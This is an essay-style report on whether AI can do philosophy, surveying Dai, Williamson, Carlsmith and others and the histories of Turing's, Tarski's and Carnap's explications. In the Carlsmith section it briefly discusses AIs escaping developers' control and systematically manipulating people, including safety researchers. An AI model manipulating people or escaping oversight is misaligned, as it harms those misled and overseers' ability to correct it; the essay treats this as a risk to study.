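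Philosophers of knowledge use models in the same way. Williamson (2018), in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, considers a lottery with 100,000 numbered tickets and one random winner. Suppose you accept any statement that is at least 95% likely to be true. You should then accept that the winning number is 5,001 or higher, and also that it is 95,000 or lower, since 95,000 tickets meet each condition. But only 90,000 tickets meet both, so you should not accept that the winning number lies between 5,001 and 95,000, even though you accept both halves of that statement. A threshold of 99% has the same problem with different numbers. If the lottery can be as large as we like, the only thresholds that avoid the problem are 0%, under which you would accept every statement, and 100%, which most people would find far too strict. People who buy real tickets do not know exactly how many others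 have bought one. The model leaves this out because including it would make the calculation much harder and distract from the problem.

On this view, philosophers should not expect many laws without exceptions, and they should stop treating every counterexample as fatal. Astronomers learn a lot from models that treat a planet as a single point. They give up such a model only when they have a better one that handles the cases the old one got wrong and reproduces what it got right. Williamson thinks that, by this measure, philosophers have made much progress without noticing. Their formal models of knowledge and meaning are far better than those of 1950, and linguists and computer scientists use them. In *Williamson on Laws and Progress in Philosophy*, Stoljar (2019) reached a similar but more general conclusion, that progress in both science and philosophy consists in better information about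 what depends on what.

Williamson adds that the study of meaning belongs to both philosophy and linguistics, so anyone who grants that linguists are making progress there must grant that philosophers are too. That is fair, but it shows only that philosophy makes progress where it overlaps with a field that is making progress. Many of the questions that worry Dai, such as what to value for its own sake, don't overlap with any such field.

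### Whether an AI scientist would also be an AI philosopher

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an essay from April 2026, applies anti-exceptionalism, the view that philosophy is nothing special, to AI. It argues that if this view is right, people who can build AI that automates the natural and formal sciences can also build AI that automates philosophy. The essay gives two reasons. First, the methods overlap, so a machine that can use the methods of the sciences should be able to use those of philosophy. Second, if thousands of researchers advance philosophy in small steps, rather than depending on rare geniuses, then many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once.

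The author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, though not confidently, and wrote the essay to circulate the opposing view. The essay quotes Dai's 2023 remark that the methods people use in science and philosophy do not look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both.

Even if Williamson is right, the inference to AI is weaker than it looks. The sciences differ greatly, including in how soon researchers discover mistakes. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, while a historian may wait decades for an archive to open. An AI could therefore be excellent at some sciences and poor at others, and philosophy could be one of the latter without being exceptional. The argument works only for an AI that has already mastered the fields with the slowest feedback. Working in parallel also requires someone to separate good results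 from bad ones before others build on them. If a thousand AI philosophers each wrote a paper overnight, an unnoticed mistake in an early one could spread through the rest.

Dai's main reply to anti-exceptionalists is that mathematics and science have formal theories, however imperfect, and philosophy has none. He thinks this is because people understand the nature of mathematics and science much better, which also lets them make faster progress in those fields and build AI that is better at them. If philosophy is just another science, anti-exceptionalists should explain why our understanding of it lags so far behind. If they deny that it lags, they should explain why formalisation, progress and AI training have gone so much better in mathematics and science.

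An anti-exceptionalist could answer that few sciences have a formal theory of their own. History, biology and physics all share Solomonoff induction, and perhaps philosophy can too, since abduction favours simple principles that explain the facts, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs that fit the data. If so, the theory Dai wants already exists, in the same rough form that scientists have.

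Philosophers do not agree on the data, which is a problem for this answer. Solomonoff induction starts from a given string of observations. Williamson counts everything you know as your evidence, but people in a philosophical dispute disagree about what they know. In the discussion under the April essay, one commenter found it strange that someone could admit that people who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem leave with more money on average, and still argue for taking both. Another pointed out that this fact is almost explicit in the statement of the problem, so defenders of taking both have already allowed for it. The two sides accept the same description of the case but disagree about which verdict a good theory has to deliver, so a formula that weighs theories against the data would rank a different theory first for each side.

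Williamson agrees that a survey would not settle which verdict to use, because even if everyone gave the same verdict on a thought experiment, an innate bias might have led them all to a false one. He advises comparing models on many points and never letting a single judgement decide. He warns that a philosopher who drops a theory at the first counterexample will probably never return to it, even if the counterexample was a mistake. This approach limits the damage from one bad judgement, but it provides no way to identify which judgements are bad.

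Another commenter said instead that the theory is missing because philosophy is a kind of thinking, and nobody has a formal theory of thinking or will get one without first making progress on consciousness. But logicians worked out what counts as a proof without knowing how mathematicians come up with one, so a standard for good philosophy might not require a theory of the mind either.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

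Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), asks for much less than Dai does. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He is mainly interested in how philosophers work out whether a concept applies to unfamiliar cases. For example, some philosophers have proposed that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a justified true belief, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Philosophers respond by changing the definition or rejecting the intuition, aiming for reflective equilibrium, in which their principles fit their judgements about cases.

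AI systems will have to do something similar. People can train them on familiar cases of honesty or helpfulness, but the systems will face decisions unlike any that humans have made. Carlsmith wants them to extend these concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which is what he means by "human-like" philosophy.

Carlsmith avoids the word "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, especially in ethics. Two careful people who ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments could start from the same moral practices, refine them differently and reach opposite answers, and perhaps no fact would show which of them was right. People might still care very much that an AI refines their concepts the way they would, even if they cannot describe how they do it. Teaching an AI philosophy may therefore be more like raising someone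 in a culture than like teaching physics. Carlsmith accepts that humans may differ in how they reflect, and he treats the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow much like that of whose wishes it should serve. His proposal does not depend on there being a right way to do philosophy, so Leahy's doubt that there is one does not count against it.

An AI would need to be both capable of human-like philosophy and disposed to do it. Carlsmith expects the capability to arrive eventually, because a system that is better than humans at everything is by definition better at this. He considers disposition the bigger problem, because such a system would know how people would extend the concept of honesty but might not be disposed to extend it the same way. Dai, however, worries mostly about an earlier period, when AI is better than people at engineering but still bad at philosophy. Carlsmith's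 argument from definition doesn't cover that period, though he grants that the timing could matter and that developers may have to work on philosophical ability to get it early.

Carlsmith does not think people should focus on building an AI that they could trust with unlimited power, whose values would have to be exactly right. He also argues that an AI's concepts have to withstand only as much pressure as that particular system puts on them. He is answering the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that we could not even build a machine that maximises paperclips, because it would end up making strange objects that it counts as paperclips and we do not. An AI that tries to be honest probably puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

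His point most relevant to Dai is that people don't have to "meta-solve" the great philosophical questions in advance, meaning become confident about how to answer them before anyone has. He agrees that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, moral status and decision theory. But people have never known everything that lies ahead, and he thinks they need only take the next few steps well. It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or escape its developers' control, and an AI that is unsure about something subtler can often ask. People also make philosophical mistakes all the time, such as misjudging whether an everyday remark was dishonest, without ruining the future.

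Manipulation is Carlsmith's main exception. Suppose an AI is advising a woman on whether to sell her house. It can tell that she will sell if it begins with the risks of waiting, and stay if it begins with her memories of the place. Any way of presenting the facts steers her, and so does the wording of any question about which way would be fair. Other cases may be too complicated or too urgent to explain to anyone. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs systematically manipulated people, it could be an existential catastrophe, and that philosophers do not yet understand very well where manipulation begins. He generally wants people to build safe AIs first and then use them to work on the more delicate philosophical problems. He worries that this order will not work for manipulation, because the AIs would already be able to manipulate the researchers they were helping.

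Carlsmith would therefore count it as real progress if an AI handled such cases in ways people would endorse on reflection, even if nobody could follow the details. He thinks researchers can start now, mostly with methods they already use for other hard-to-check work. They could train AIs on excellent human examples, preferably of people dealing with a new case in practice. They could also let AIs reflect on their principles, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting, and observe what they conclude. But he concedes that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. Forecasters can't yet check a prediction for 2040, but they can practise on predictions for next month and soon see whether they were right. Ethics has no such check, and philosophers may still be wrong even if they come to agree.

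Carlsmith could answer Dai's challenge by saying that he does not need a formal theory, since parents teach children to be honest without one. But his appeal to what people would endorse "on reflection" raises a difficulty. People may endorse a conclusion because they have thought well or because someone has skilfully led them to it, and only the first kind of endorsement should count. Telling the two apart requires knowing which influences on a person's thinking are manipulative, and that is the question on which he most needs AI to reason well.

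### Competence as a by-product of intelligence

Carlsmith's expectation that capability will come eventually rests on a definition. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, the pseudonym of a writer who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues instead from human history. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and being right about Newcomb's problem didn't help anyone do that. But selection still produced a general ability to reason, which people have used to learn things they cannot directly verify. They know, for instance, that stars too far away to see still exist, and that the universe did not appear five minutes ago looking billions of years old. The author thinks philosophers also know some harder things, such as that logical positivism is false. Developers will presumably aim at philosophical competence more directly than evolution did, so the author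 concludes that we should expect their systems eventually to be better at philosophy than we are.

Someone might object that people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would not explain knowledge about whether God exists or about the nature of time. If moral truths did depend on our attitudes, they would be easier for AI to discover, because we can check what people would care about in other circumstances. Another objection is that a machine that feels nothing might fail to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AI learns many of our intuitions from human writing, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, people should build conscious AIs for the purpose.

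Williamson's account of thought experiments helps explain how philosophical knowledge could be a by-product, since on his view philosophers use an ability that people need for ordinary choices. But the account also suggests that, because this ability developed for ordinary choices, it is less trustworthy in imagined cases that don't resemble them, such as a game against a nearly perfect predictor.

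The author's examples raise a related difficulty, because Dai is concerned with questions on which thoughtful people disagree, and hardly anyone seriously doubts that distant stars exist. Another example, the Sleeping Beauty problem, is contested. Experimenters toss a coin and put a woman to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she has to say how confident she is that the coin landed heads. The author claims to know that the answer is a third, but some philosophers are just as sure that it is a half. At least one side is wrong, so general intelligence does not always lead to the right answer.

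Dai's challenge is a particular problem for this argument. Neither understanding quantum mechanics nor doing philosophy helped our ancestors leave more descendants, so both are by-products of the same general ability. Yet people have made much more progress in physics than in philosophy. If the analogy with humans holds, AI should also be better at physics than at philosophy, which is what Dai fears. It is also unclear whether developers will aim for philosophical competence, since Dai expects them to spend more on the technical skills that customers pay for.

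The author does not find it obvious that superintelligence would bring superhuman philosophical ability, partly because careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. A man who starts out believing that only his own nation's suffering matters could remove every contradiction from his views and still be badly wrong. The author gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks it likely that even AIs that fell short would be closer to those answers than humans are. The second claim is easier to defend against Dai, since an AI could be much worse at philosophy than at physics and still be better at philosophy than we are. The author also suggests having philosophers grade the first AIs, which would then grade the next generation, and so on, but the argument from evolution does not depend on this.

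### Doing without a definition

These writers do not need to say exactly what philosophy is. Williamson accepts that a question can belong to both philosophy and physics. Carlsmith picks out the one philosophical activity that matters for his purpose and mentions several others, and the argument from evolution relies on an ability that is not specific to philosophy. Leahy's complaint that metaphilosophy covers everything is therefore a weak objection to their views.

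People need to recognise good philosophy when an AI produces it. Suppose an AI writes two essays on whether it is manipulative to choose the order in which someone hears the facts. The essays reach opposite conclusions, and each convinces most of its readers. Making the AI more intelligent in general will not help readers choose between them, because an AI that reasons better will probably also persuade better by default.

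Williamson's method would help more. Readers could ask which essay's principles better explain clear cases, such as brainwashing and honest advice. If each essay contained a precise model, readers could work out its consequences themselves, however eloquent the prose. But every model leaves things out, and someone has to judge which omissions are harmless. Williamson says philosophers are still learning to do this, and a persuasive AI could mislead them.

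Carlsmith hopes researchers will learn to inspect how an AI reached its conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. That would make bad reasoning easier to spot in a well-written essay. But to use such inspections, researchers would need at least a rough account of how good philosophical reasoning works, which is a modest version of what Dai is asking for.

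## Whether research can begin before the problem is defined

Nobody has exactly defined good philosophical reasoning, so even a rough account of it has to start from a vague concept. Leahy thinks the concept is too broad to guide research, but people have often begun work on concepts that were still vague. In the 1930s logicians gave exact definitions of effective calculability and truth, which had both been vague until then. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later tried to define exactly how much support evidence gives to a prediction, with mixed results.

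We can use these cases to examine what the researchers had before they had a definition, and when an outsider could have told that they were making progress. The cases cannot show that vagueness is harmless, because we remember the first two for their success, and plenty of vague ideas have led nowhere.

### What a person does when calculating

Mathematicians in the early 1930s knew roughly what they meant by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes such a method as a finite number of exact instructions that a person can follow with pencil and paper and without insight, as in long division. This rough idea was enough to show that a method existed, because anyone who had found one could present it. But showing that *no* method exists for some problem requires a claim about every possible method, and that requires a definition.

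David Hilbert had posed a problem of this kind. He wanted a procedure that would determine whether any given formula of elementary logic is provable. Proving that no such procedure exists would require first saying exactly what a procedure is.

The English mathematician Alan Turing defined a number as computable if a certain simple kind of machine can write down its decimal (*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, 1936). The machine has a finite number of internal configurations and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the current configuration determine what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which configuration comes next. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, using only four configurations.

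Turing described his machines first and justified his definition later. He conceded that any argument for it had to appeal to intuition and was therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He thought the real question was which processes a person can carry out in computing a number (in 1936, a "computer" was usually a person), and he answered it by breaking that person's work into its parts.

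People normally calculate by writing symbols on paper, which we can imagine divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. They often use both dimensions of the page, but they could always manage with a single row of squares, so a tape will do. They can use only a finite number of different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart. This restricts them little, since they can combine a few symbols into longer ones, as we do when we write 17.

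A person can also take in only so much at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. We have to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil. He assumed that the number of relevant states of mind is finite too, because otherwise some would be so alike that people would confuse them. Anyone who has more to keep track of can write it down.

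Turing then split the work into steps so small that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In one step, a person changes at most one symbol or shifts attention to a square a short distance away, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. What she sees and her state of mind determine which step she takes. For example, a clerk adding 47 and 38 sees the 7 and the 8, writes 5, and moves left, remembering to carry one. She then sees the 4 and the 3 and writes 8, but she would have written 7 if she had not been carrying one.

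A machine can copy all of this. Turing gave it one configuration for each of the clerk's states of mind and a table that lists what she would do in each state for each symbol she might see. The machine can compute any number the clerk can.

"State of mind" is itself a vague phrase, and Turing showed how to do without it. Suppose the clerk stops after every step and forgets the work. Before leaving, she must write a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. These notes replace her states of mind, and anybody can read them. In Dai's model of philosophical reasoning, by contrast, the reasoner updates a state that nobody can observe. A philosopher who forgot everything after each step would need a note recording how her sense of a good argument had changed, and nobody knows how to write one.

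Turing's exact definition let him prove things that he had not built into it. He designed a "universal" machine that can do the work of any other machine if its tape begins with a description of that machine. He also settled Hilbert's problem. First he proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. Then he showed how to write, for any given machine, a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A procedure that could tell which formulas are provable could therefore tell which machines print a 0. No machine can do that, so the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist.

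### Three definitions of the same functions

By then the American logician Alonzo Church already had a definition. It had grown out of his failed attempt, recounted in Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, to build a new foundation for mathematics that would avoid the known paradoxes. Two of his students, Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, proved that his system contradicted itself, but the part without the logical axioms was consistent. This part, the λ-calculus, is a notation for functions with rules for substituting one expression for another. Kleene had found that he could define a great many functions of whole numbers in it, and in late 1933 or early 1934 Church suggested that it could define every function that people can effectively calculate.

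Kurt Gödel, who was visiting Princeton at the time, was sceptical. In his lectures there in 1934 he defined another class of functions, the general recursive functions, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. You can work out the values of such a function from a set of equations by substitution. Addition, for example, needs only two equations:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Applying the second equation twice turns 2 + 2 into ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1, and applying the first then gives (2 + 1) + 1, or 4. Gödel did not at first offer this class of functions as a definition of effective calculability. But Kleene proved that it contains exactly the functions that the λ-calculus can define, and in 1936 Church's *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* defined effective calculability in both ways.

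In an appendix added to his own paper that August, Turing outlined a proof that his definition agreed with Church's. For any sequence that the λ-calculus can define, he described a machine that works through the expressions the defining formula can be converted into until it reaches one that stands for the next digit. In the other direction, he assigned a number to each complete state of a machine and its tape. The machine's table then becomes a rule for getting from one number to the next, and the λ-calculus can express that rule. The following year, Turing's *Computability and λ-definability* showed that his computable functions, Church's λ-definable functions and the general recursive functions are the same.

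Leahy was thinking of this agreement between definitions of computability when he conceded that there might be something deep to find in metaphilosophy too. However, Gödel knew that two of the definitions agreed, and according to Zach, apparently only Turing's work convinced him that they captured computability.

The likely reason is a gap in Church's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* describes. Church treated a calculation as a kind of proof in a logical system, and argued that if every step of the proof is recursive, so is the function being calculated. But mathematicians might discover a new kind of rule whose steps are not recursive. Church knew of this possibility but did not take it very seriously. He wrote to a doubter that a counterexample would require "the discovery of an utterly new principle of logic".

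Turing argued from the limits of the person doing the calculating, so he did not have to guess what principles people might discover. These limits apply to new rules as well as old ones, provided that someone has to follow the rules one step at a time. The logician Robin Gandy considered this an informal proof that Turing's machines can compute every calculable function. The encyclopedia is more favorable to Church and finds nothing circular in his argument, so people still disagree about how large the gap between the two arguments was.

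Gödel's hesitation matters for metaphilosophy because several formulations can agree and still leave out the same thing. Three research groups might arrive at the same account of good philosophical reasoning because their members all read the same books as students. To rule out a shared omission, they would also need an argument like Turing's that nothing is missing.

Even Turing's argument has not removed every doubt. Israel (2002), in *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, discusses how Gödel and Gandy later raised, in very different ways, the possibility of procedures that do not reduce to Turing's basic steps. But Gödel also saw Turing's analysis as a model for work on other concepts, and from 1946 he tried to extend it to provability, according to the University of Helsinki's *Computability Course Lecture 1*. The lecture also lists other informal ideas for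 which mathematicians have proposed exact counterparts, such as the area under a curve, so the success with calculability was not an isolated case.

Kleene considered becoming a philosopher. In an interview on Princeton University's website, he recalled hesitating because it was hard to know whether you could ever prove a philosophical theory, or whether other theories were just as credible. Strictly speaking, nobody can prove the Church-Turing thesis, which he helped support, because it equates an exact concept with an informal one. But a single function that people can calculate and Turing machines cannot would refute it.

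### A test for definitions of truth

Hartry Field writes in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972) that in the early 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers thought the notion of truth was illegitimate and had no place in a scientific picture of the world. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski thought this suspicion had been justified, because every attempt to say in general what truth is had failed and apparently sound arguments about truth had led to contradictions.

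In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) explained for a wider audience how he had dealt with this some years earlier. People call beliefs, sentences and propositions true, but he began by limiting the subject to sentences. The same words can be true in one language and meaningless in another, so he defined truth for one language at a time, and only for languages with exactly specified grammar and rules of proof. He thought the problem has only approximate solutions for English or Polish.

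Before giving a definition, Tarski also stated what any acceptable definition has to achieve. It has to imply, for example, that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This sounds empty, but the quotation marks matter. The first half of the statement is about a sentence, and the second half is about snow. The general pattern is

(T) X is true if, and only if, p

where p is any sentence of the language and X is a name for that sentence. A definition is adequate if every statement of this form follows from it. Tarski's name for this adequacy condition was Convention T, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* notes. He insisted that the pattern is not itself a definition of truth. It is a test for definitions.

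The test works well for two reasons. First, people who disagree about the nature of truth can nearly all accept that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Second, although each statement of this kind is trivial, together they determine which sentences are true. Suppose two rival definitions both pass the test, and call the properties they define true₁ and true₂. Then "snow is white" is true₁ if and only if snow is white, and true₂ if and only if snow is white. So it is true₁ if and only if it is true₂, and the same goes for every other sentence of the language.

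Passing the test took more work, because a language can have infinitely many sentences and nobody can list them all. Tarski started with phrases such as "x is white", which snow satisfies and coal does not. He specified which objects satisfy the simplest phrases, and then how satisfying a longer phrase depends on satisfying its parts. For example, coal satisfies "x is white or x is black" because it satisfies the second part. A full sentence, with no x left open, is satisfied either by everything or by nothing, and Tarski called it true if everything satisfies it. He could prove from this definition that exactly one of any two contradictory sentences is true, and that in most branches of mathematics some true sentences have no proof.

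He could also prove that some languages cannot define their own truth. Suppose that a language has names for its own sentences, obeys ordinary logic and contains a word "true" that passes the test. Now let s be the sentence "s is not true". The pattern (T) yields

s is true if, and only if, s is not true

which is a contradiction. The language of arithmetic can express a sentence like s, because numbers can serve as names for sentences, so no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. To define truth for a language, Tarski had to use a second language that is "essentially richer" in its logic. Defining truth for the second language requires a third, and so on.

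This theorem is about truth and does not apply directly to good reasoning. But a theory of philosophical reasoning would also have to judge arguments about itself, and it might run into a similar problem. If it did, an exact adequacy condition would help researchers prove that the full goal is impossible and then look for the closest achievable one, as Tarski did.

Tarski wrote that he did not understand what was at stake in disputes about the "right" conception of truth, and he did not claim that his own was the right one. He said he would not feel hurt if a world congress voted to keep the word "true" for some other conception and to call his "frue". He recommended making each concept exact and giving each its own name.

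Researchers could follow this advice by defining one kind of good reasoning exactly and letting others argue about whether to call it philosophy. Dai could not follow it fully, though. If two exact standards of reasoning lead to opposite conclusions about whether insects matter morally, an AI would still need a way to choose between them, even if they had different names.

### Carnap's rule for learning from experience

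Carnap called what Turing and Tarski had done explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purposes. In 1950 he listed four requirements for a good explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place, exact, fruitful (meaning that it lets us state general laws), and as simple as the other three requirements allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that much work on the meaning of probability is explication in this sense.

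Carnap's main example was probability, and he began by separating two concepts that share the name. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, statistical probability is a long-run frequency that we find by observation, such as the rate of lung cancer in some group of people. The other concept is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and Carnap wanted to make it exact, as a kind of logic for uncertain inferences.

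He arrived at a family of rules. For trials that can turn out in only two ways, such as success and failure, the rule is

probability that the next trial succeeds = (s + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where s is the number of successes so far, n is the number of trials, and λ (lambda) is a number that the user picks. Before any trials, the rule puts the probability at one half. The value of λ determines how strongly it holds on to that starting point, as if the user had already seen λ imaginary trials and half of them had succeeded.

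Suppose that 8 of 10 trials have succeeded. With λ = 2, the probability of another success is 9/12, or 0.75. With λ = 10, it is 13/20, or 0.65. The theory does not fix λ. With λ = 0, the probability equals the observed frequency, 0.8, and with a very large λ it stays close to one half whatever the results.

More evidence reduces the disagreement. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the two users would say 0.799 and 0.797. But a user with λ = 1,000 would still say 0.65, and for any larger number of trials with the same success rate, some value of λ would also give 0.65. Carnap could accept this because he thought that statements about support are true or false only within a chosen framework. Once the framework has fixed the measure of support, logic alone determines how strongly given evidence supports a given hypothesis, but it does not determine which framework to choose.

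The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a deeper problem. Say that an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Suppose people have examined ten emeralds and all were green, and therefore also grue. Carnap's rule with λ = 2 gives a probability of 11/12 that the next emerald is green if we sort emeralds into green and not green, and the same probability that it is grue if we sort them into grue and not grue. But if nobody examines the next emerald before 2100, it can be grue only if it is blue. The same rule and evidence then make it very probable that the emerald is green and very probable that it is blue.

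Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words you start with. We have to mention a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen" (blue if examined before that date, and otherwise green), would have to mention a date to define "green".

Carnap's rule only partly meets his own requirements. It is exact and simple, and it was fruitful enough to show how much freedom was left. But it is only partly similar to the concept it was meant to replace. We think that past green emeralds support a prediction of green and not of blue, but the rule gives that result only if someone has already chosen the right categories. A theory of philosophical reasoning could easily fail in the same way if it had an exact formula for weighing considerations but left its users to do all the difficult thinking when they decided what to count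 as a consideration.

A later project in the same tradition started from an explicit list of requirements and got further. Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) sought a theory of reasonable doubt about unproved mathematical claims, but complained that it was not clear "what would count as a satisfactory solution". They collected requirements that others had proposed since 1950, for instance that a reasoner with no way to work out a distant digit of π should think it about 10% likely to be a 7. They then stated a single condition in terms of a market, where a reasoner's probability for a claim is the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Roughly, no efficiently computable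 trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at those prices. They found an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that many of the older requirements follow from it. They admit that the algorithm is impractical, that it does not choose what to think about, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also works only for claims in a formal language, many of which a proof will eventually settle, whereas nothing similar would ever settle a philosophical claim such as "you should take only the opaque box" in Newcomb's problem.

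### Six milestones

Turing, Tarski and Carnap each began with a vague concept and narrowed it. Turing studied calculation by fixed rules and left out how mathematicians choose what to calculate. Tarski defined truth only for sentences in exact languages, and Carnap focused on one of two kinds of probability. Their work supports both the people who told Dai to narrow the question and Dai's view that research can begin without a finished definition.

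It also suggests what to look for while a theory is unfinished. The milestones listed below are original to this report. Each is a result, stated in advance, that would show progress in the research.

1. Agreed clear cases. Members of rival schools agree that certain pieces of philosophical reasoning are good and others bad.
2. An adequacy condition stated first. Researchers publish a test before they build a theory, and a theory could fail it.
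3. A model that runs without human steering. Nobody has to adjust it or choose its categories for each new question.
4. A checkable result that its makers did not put in. Other people can verify it without accepting the whole theory.
5. Independent formulations that coincide. People who start from different ideas end up with theories that reach the same verdicts.
6. A prediction on held-out cases that could fail. The makers commit themselves before they see the cases.

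The three older projects met these milestones to different degrees.

| Milestone | Calculability | Truth | Inductive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed clear cases | Yes, such as long division | Yes, such as "snow is white" | Some, such as a symmetrical die |
| Adequacy condition stated first | No formal one | Yes, Convention T | Yes, but too weak to select one rule |
| Runs without steering | Yes | No, since it is a definition and not a procedure | Only after someone picks λ and the categories |
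| Checkable result not put in | Yes, that no machine can decide provability | Yes, that arithmetic cannot define its own truth | Partly, in showing how much the choice of λ matters |
| Independent formulations coincide | Yes, three of them | Yes, by proof, for all definitions that pass | No, different values of λ conflict |
| Prediction that could fail | Yes, and no counterexample has won acceptance | Hardly needed, since the condition covers every sentence | Possible after someone picks λ and the categories |

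Turing succeeded without a formal adequacy condition and Tarski without a model that runs, so a project can miss a milestone and still do well. But both had clear cases that people agreed on, and they probably needed them. If people had disagreed about whether long division was a calculation, Turing's readers could not have judged whether his machines captured the idea of calculation.

### What philosophical reasoning has today

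Philosophical reasoning has partly reached the first milestone. Philosophers of every school agree that it is bad reasoning to change the meaning of a word halfway through an argument or to assume the conclusion. Most would also agree that the stopped-clock case is a serious objection to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and that the logical positivists had a problem when their verification principle failed its own test.

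However, the clearest examples of good or bad philosophical reasoning are mistakes, and most of these would be mistakes in any subject. Philosophers agree much less about which arguments establish something. They even disagree about how much a good objection achieves. Williamson, for example, thinks philosophers give up theories too quickly when they meet a counterexample. Disputes such as the one over Newcomb's problem can't serve as clear examples, because each side thinks the other is reasoning badly.

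The second milestone is missing. Dai hopes for an understanding as good as our understanding of mathematics, but that aim does not tell anyone which theories to reject. Reflective equilibrium is closer to a test, but it is too easy to pass because views can fit together perfectly and still be badly wrong.

Better tests are not hard to think of. A theory should not rate an argument more highly after someone rewrites it more eloquently with the same premises and conclusion. It should not accept a form of argument in one debate and reject it in another without identifying a relevant difference. These tests would exclude some theories, including any that ranks essays by how many readers they convince. But many others would pass, and both sides of the dispute over Newcomb's problem probably could too. Carnap had roughly the same problem, since too many rules satisfied his sensible conditions.

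Dai could answer that Turing also began without a formal test and got his results by studying what a person does. Dai's three-part model attempts the same kind of study, but its steps are far too large. Turing's steps, such as reading a digit or moving one square to the left, are so small that nobody wonders how a clerk does them. A step like "Evaluate this argument" is what a theory of philosophical reasoning has to explain. An analysis like Turing's would have to break evaluation into steps that both sides of a dispute could follow without relying on their own sense of what is convincing.

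An experiment could show whether there are enough clear cases to begin. Researchers could collect several hundred pairs of arguments, with both arguments in a pair supporting the same conclusion, and ask philosophers from opposing camps to judge separately which argument in each pair is better. Many of the pairs should support conclusions that the judges reject. If the camps mostly agreed, even about arguments for views they oppose, researchers would have their clear cases. They could then write an adequacy condition and ask the camps to accept it before anyone knew which theories would pass.

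Such agreement might still come from shared training, so it would be better to use judges from different philosophical traditions. If the camps agreed only about mistakes that every logic textbook covers, the complaint about breadth would be much stronger, because there would be no sign of a distinct skill for a theory to describe.

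## Whether existing formal models capture philosophical reasoning

Some philosophers have written theories of good reasoning as computer programs. A Swiss and German team did this for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit each other. John Pollock did it for reasons that later evidence can overturn, in a program called OSCAR. Both theories are exact enough to run, so people can find out what they imply by running them instead of arguing about it. But users must supply both programs with a lot of material, and preparing it is often the hardest part of philosophy.

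### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Reflective equilibrium is most popular in ethics, but some philosophers consider it the method of philosophy in general. Critics say the usual descriptions of it are too vague to guide anyone, or that there may be no consistent idea behind them. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model in response to these criticisms.

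The model starts with a *sentence pool*, a list of the sentences relevant to some topic and their negations. It also has a list of deductively valid *arguments* whose premises and conclusions come from the pool. Both lists stay fixed.

A person's *commitments* are the sentences she currently accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in ways that only the arguments reveal. Her *theory* is a fully consistent set of principles, which are sentences from the pool. Its content is those principles and everything that follows from them by the listed arguments.

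The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Beisbart and colleagues used these weights in their examples, but the model allows any three that are not negative and add up to 1. The three quantities are

account = 1 − (d / n)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1) / c)²

faithfulness = 1 − (e / n)²

where n is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

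Account measures how well the theory fits her commitments. The value of d is the sum of 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot, where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. Faithfulness measures how much of her starting point she has kept, and e is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed. Because of the squares, a first departure from a perfect fit lowers the score only a little, and later ones lower it more.

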